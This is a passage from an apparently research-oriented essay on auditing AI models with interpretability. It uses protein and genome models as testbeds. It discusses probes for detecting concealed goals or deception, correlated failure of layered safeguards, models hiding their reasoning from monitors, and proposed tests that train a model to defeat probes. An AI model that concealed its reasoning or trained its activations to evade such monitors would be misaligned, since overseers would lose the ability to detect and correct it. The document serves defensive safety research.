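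The filter is also only as reliable as the test it uses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls interpretability results on biological models preliminary and mostly correlational. Passing a correlational test doesn't show that a method can identify what the network uses.

### Is biology specially at fault?

One could object that every validation on an honest language model has the same limit. Correctly identifying the language of a sentence doesn't show that a probe would find a concealed goal. Smith and colleagues support this objection, since the shortage of labelled examples of strategic deception affects every detector. They note that many of the problems they describe also affect methods that don't read activations, such as asking a model whether it has just lied. Past performance on honest cases also isn't enough to show that a detector will generalise from simple lies to strategic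 deception, although they point out that such generalisation has often worked in machine learning.

The objection is right that neither tests on biological models nor tests on honest language models show what share of its reasoning a model conceals. But biological models also differ from the audited model in other ways. A test on an honest language model can use the same type of network, and sometimes the same model that will be audited.

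Biology offers more reliable labels than language models do, so it is useful for finding basic flaws in a method. Language models are better for estimating how well the method will do in an audit.

### Interpretability as one layer of defence

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in May 2025 that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He had previously believed interpretability was the only realistic way to get them. His reasons include errors in current tools, the lack of ground truth about what happens inside a model, and the difficulty of proving that something is absent. A capable model might also learn to make its computations hard to read. He is not very confident about how far future research could change this.

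Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence. For example, a probe that needs little compute could screen everything a model does and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it flags something, such as having another model read the first model's written reasoning. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to find evidence of misalignment than to rule it out. Biological tests fit this view reasonably well because they can expose errors in the tools, but they don't make it easier to prove that a language model has no hidden plan.

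Nanda thinks that even an inaccurate method is worth including if its errors are unrelated to those of the other layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why this condition matters. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time.

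Even a small amount of overlap matters. Suppose some common cause disables every safeguard at once with probability $c$, and otherwise each fails independently with probability $x$. Then

$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,x^{10}$$

If $c$ is 1 percent and each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time overall, the second term is negligible and the chance that all ten fail is about 1 percent. That is 100 million times the chance if failures were independent. Concealment could be a common cause, for example if a model behaves well during tests and several kinds of probe classify its activations as harmless.

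Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to see which would fail under the same conditions. The interpretability technique they considered was representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then changes them. They conclude that it could fail if deceptive tendencies emerged early in training, before anyone applied it, but would be unaffected by several conditions that would make other techniques fail. This supports Nanda's case for including interpretability, though the analysis is based on argument rather than measured failures.

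### Information that survived filtering

The nearest existing case in biology is Evo 2, whose developers left data on viruses that infect humans out of its training set as a safety measure. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that some of the information the filter was meant to exclude was still present in Evo 2's hidden layers. The signal was weak, with a correlation of about 0.2 (where 1 is perfect), and Wei and colleagues consider it too unreliable for easy misuse.

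For auditing, this case shows that developers can't infer what a model represents from what they left out of its training data. Examining the model's internals can reveal information they believed the model lacked.

But filtering differs from concealment because it changes which examples a model learns from without rewarding the model for making its activations harder to read. Whatever remained in Evo 2 was not hidden from researchers. Detecting what a filter left behind therefore does not show that a method can detect something that training has hidden from it.

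### Designs that could narrow the gap

Held-out monitors have the most supporting evidence. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a language model to behave better using only probes for harmfulness or dishonesty as the training signal. When the probes stayed fixed, training moved the activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the harmful behaviour continued. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers decreased and honesty improved. A new probe trained on the resulting model could still detect each property about as well as one trained on the original model.

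That result is evidence against the worry, raised in the dispute over training on internals, that repeatedly updating a probe would leave nothing for later probes to find. It doesn't settle which design is best. In a similar experiment on harmfulness by Fel and colleagues, a fixed direction read from a frozen copy of the model reduced harm more at the same level of usefulness and kept the trained model easier to monitor. The fresh honesty probes also depended on examples of models told to lie, so their success may not extend to lies that nobody requested.

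Auditors could also compare the model with a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier in training. This would give auditors of a frontier model the reference model they often lack. Developers could save a series of checkpoints and fit a probe to each to see whether a concept's direction drifts or disappears during training. Nobody has yet shown that this would expose concealment, and it would help little if the concealment began before the first checkpoint, as in the early deception that Dung and Mai describe.

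Auditors could also combine methods so that a model would have to fool all of them at once, and biological models could help them choose which methods to combine. Suppose a probe and an SAE each miss 10 percent of known binding sites in ESM-2. If their misses are independent, about 1 percent of sites should be missed by both. If 6 percent are missed by both, the methods tend to miss the same sites, and a clean result from the second adds much less evidence than it seems to. This way of choosing monitors is untested for language models. The overlap might also be greater in a model that hides its reasoning, so a low figure from ESM-2 would be encouraging but not conclusive.

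The most direct use of biology would be to alter a model so that known information becomes harder to read. Fel and colleagues come close to this with their medical imaging models, but they didn't study protein or genome models. For ESM-2, the test could work as follows:

1. Researchers train a probe to find zinc-binding sites, and set aside several other methods that will play no part in the training.
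2. They train ESM-2 further on predicting hidden amino acids, with a penalty like the one Wehner and Fritz used, which is large when the probe detects a known binding site.
3. They check whether the altered model still predicts the amino acids at binding sites as well as before, and whether it still uses information about the sites to do so. If it doesn't, training may have removed the information instead of hiding it.
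4. They run the methods they set aside and count how many sites each one finds at different strengths of the penalty.

No one has tried this test on protein models either. Its main advantage is that the ground truth stays fixed however much training changes ESM-2. Researchers could fit new probes with reliable labels and measure how quickly each method loses accuracy as the pressure grows, which is much harder to do for deception. This would filter methods better than tests on unaltered models do, because it would reject those that fail under even slight pressure.

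In a harder version, a second team would know which methods the first team planned to use and would choose the alteration to defeat them. That would imitate some of the advantages of a model that knows how it will be examined. But only the second team would have this knowledge, since ESM-2 can't learn about its examiners from protein sequences or recognise that someone is testing it.
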